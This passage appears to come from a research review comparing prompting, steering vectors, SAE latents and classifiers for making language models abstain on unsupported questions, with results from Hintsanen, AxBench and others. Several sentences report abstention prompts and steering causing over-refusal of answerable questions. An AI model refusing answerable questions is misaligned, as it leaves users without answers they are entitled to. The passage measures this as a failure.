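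Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave unsupported answers to 38% of the 40 questions and GPT-4o to 30%. With it, neither model gave any, but each abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. One abstention in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and zero unsupported answers in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 9%.

Weaker models follow such instructions less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo still gave unsupported answers to 6% of the questions. When Hintsanen gave the models 100 TruthfulQA questions with no accompanying text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62, while the other two abstained on all of them. (That test counted every answer as an error, even a correct one, so it measures obedience to the instruction more than good judgement.)

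Hintsanen combined the instruction with a gate that needs no access to the model's internals:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is how stable the answer is when someone rephrases the question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. By itself, the gate let through every answerable question, but with both GPT-4o models it failed on 70% of the questions with contradictory sources. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, which the gate counted as support.

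The results give little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that good control requires both mechanisms. On the 50 questions, adding the gate to the instruction changed none of the overall scores for the two GPT-4o models and fixed one more question for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers in the test without accompanying text, but C is always zero in that test. If the three samples also disagree completely, A is 1/3 and S is at least 0.556, so the gate blocks the answer whatever the value of P. The gate may therefore have responded to the missing text as much as to any uncertainty in the model.

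These models are several generations old, and the experiment mostly tested whether they could tell what a supplied text contains, which is a different task from recognising a gap in memory. An instruction can also cause severe over-refusal, as the prompt encouraging abstention did in Hasanov and colleagues' experiment with questions about images.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

The largest comparison of prompting with steering concerns a different task, in which a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge model rated how well each reply expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. Each rating ran from 0 to 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

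score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't make up for ruined text by expressing the concept strongly. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected a concept in existing text. The table gives averages over both models.

| | Steering score, 0 to 2 | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
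| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference in means was the best detector, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. A probe's weights detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse. Badly chosen steering strengths are unlikely to explain this, because Wu and colleagues tuned the strength for each concept. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the difference in means stayed at 0.24.

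Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. Its much higher steering score suggests that a good part of the gap comes from the usual methods of finding a vector, more than from the idea of adding one.

The SAE result was probably too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues relied on labels that another language model had written for the latents, and some of those labels were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched latents to the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent. In Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, though prompting still worked better.

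Jørgensen and Hansen's result is limited evidence about abstention because they could keep whichever latents had clear labels and a strong effect on the output, whereas a developer who wants abstention needs one particular behaviour. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

AxBench doesn't include abstention, where prompting's lead may be smaller. A model can always follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, it has to recognise when it doesn't know. A fixed steering vector doesn't solve that problem either.

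### Where steering keeps an advantage

Steering doesn't require training the model's weights, and a few dozen questions of each kind can be enough to build a vector. But it saves only a modest amount of compute over a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues needed 8 to 78 minutes on one GPU to find a model's circuit and at most nine more minutes to train the classifier, and a plain probe takes even less compute. Steering also requires labelled questions of both kinds to choose a strength that doesn't cause heavy over-refusal.

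Steering's adjustable strength is more useful. A service could use the same model with a high α for questions about medicine and a low one for pub trivia. CASAL's strength is fixed once training ends, and a prompt can only be adjusted by rewording it. But a classifier's threshold is as easy to change as α, and changing it can't push the activations outside their natural range. Steering therefore has no clear advantage over a good detector for a developer who only wants to stop some answers from reaching users.

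Steering can change the reply, which a detector can't. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier identified many answerable questions on which the model was about to abstain, and steering toward answering could make the model answer them. One way to do this is to strongly amplify the commitment-promoting components. An obvious next experiment would be to apply that amplification only when the classifier judges a question answerable, and to check whether the answers are right and the text remains intact.

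In research, steering can test whether a particular feature influences the choice between answering and abstaining, which neither prompts nor classifiers can do.

Many developers use closed models through an interface that gives no access to activations, so they can't use steering, CASAL or the circuit classifier. They can still write instructions, compare several sampled answers and, if the provider reveals them, use the output probabilities.
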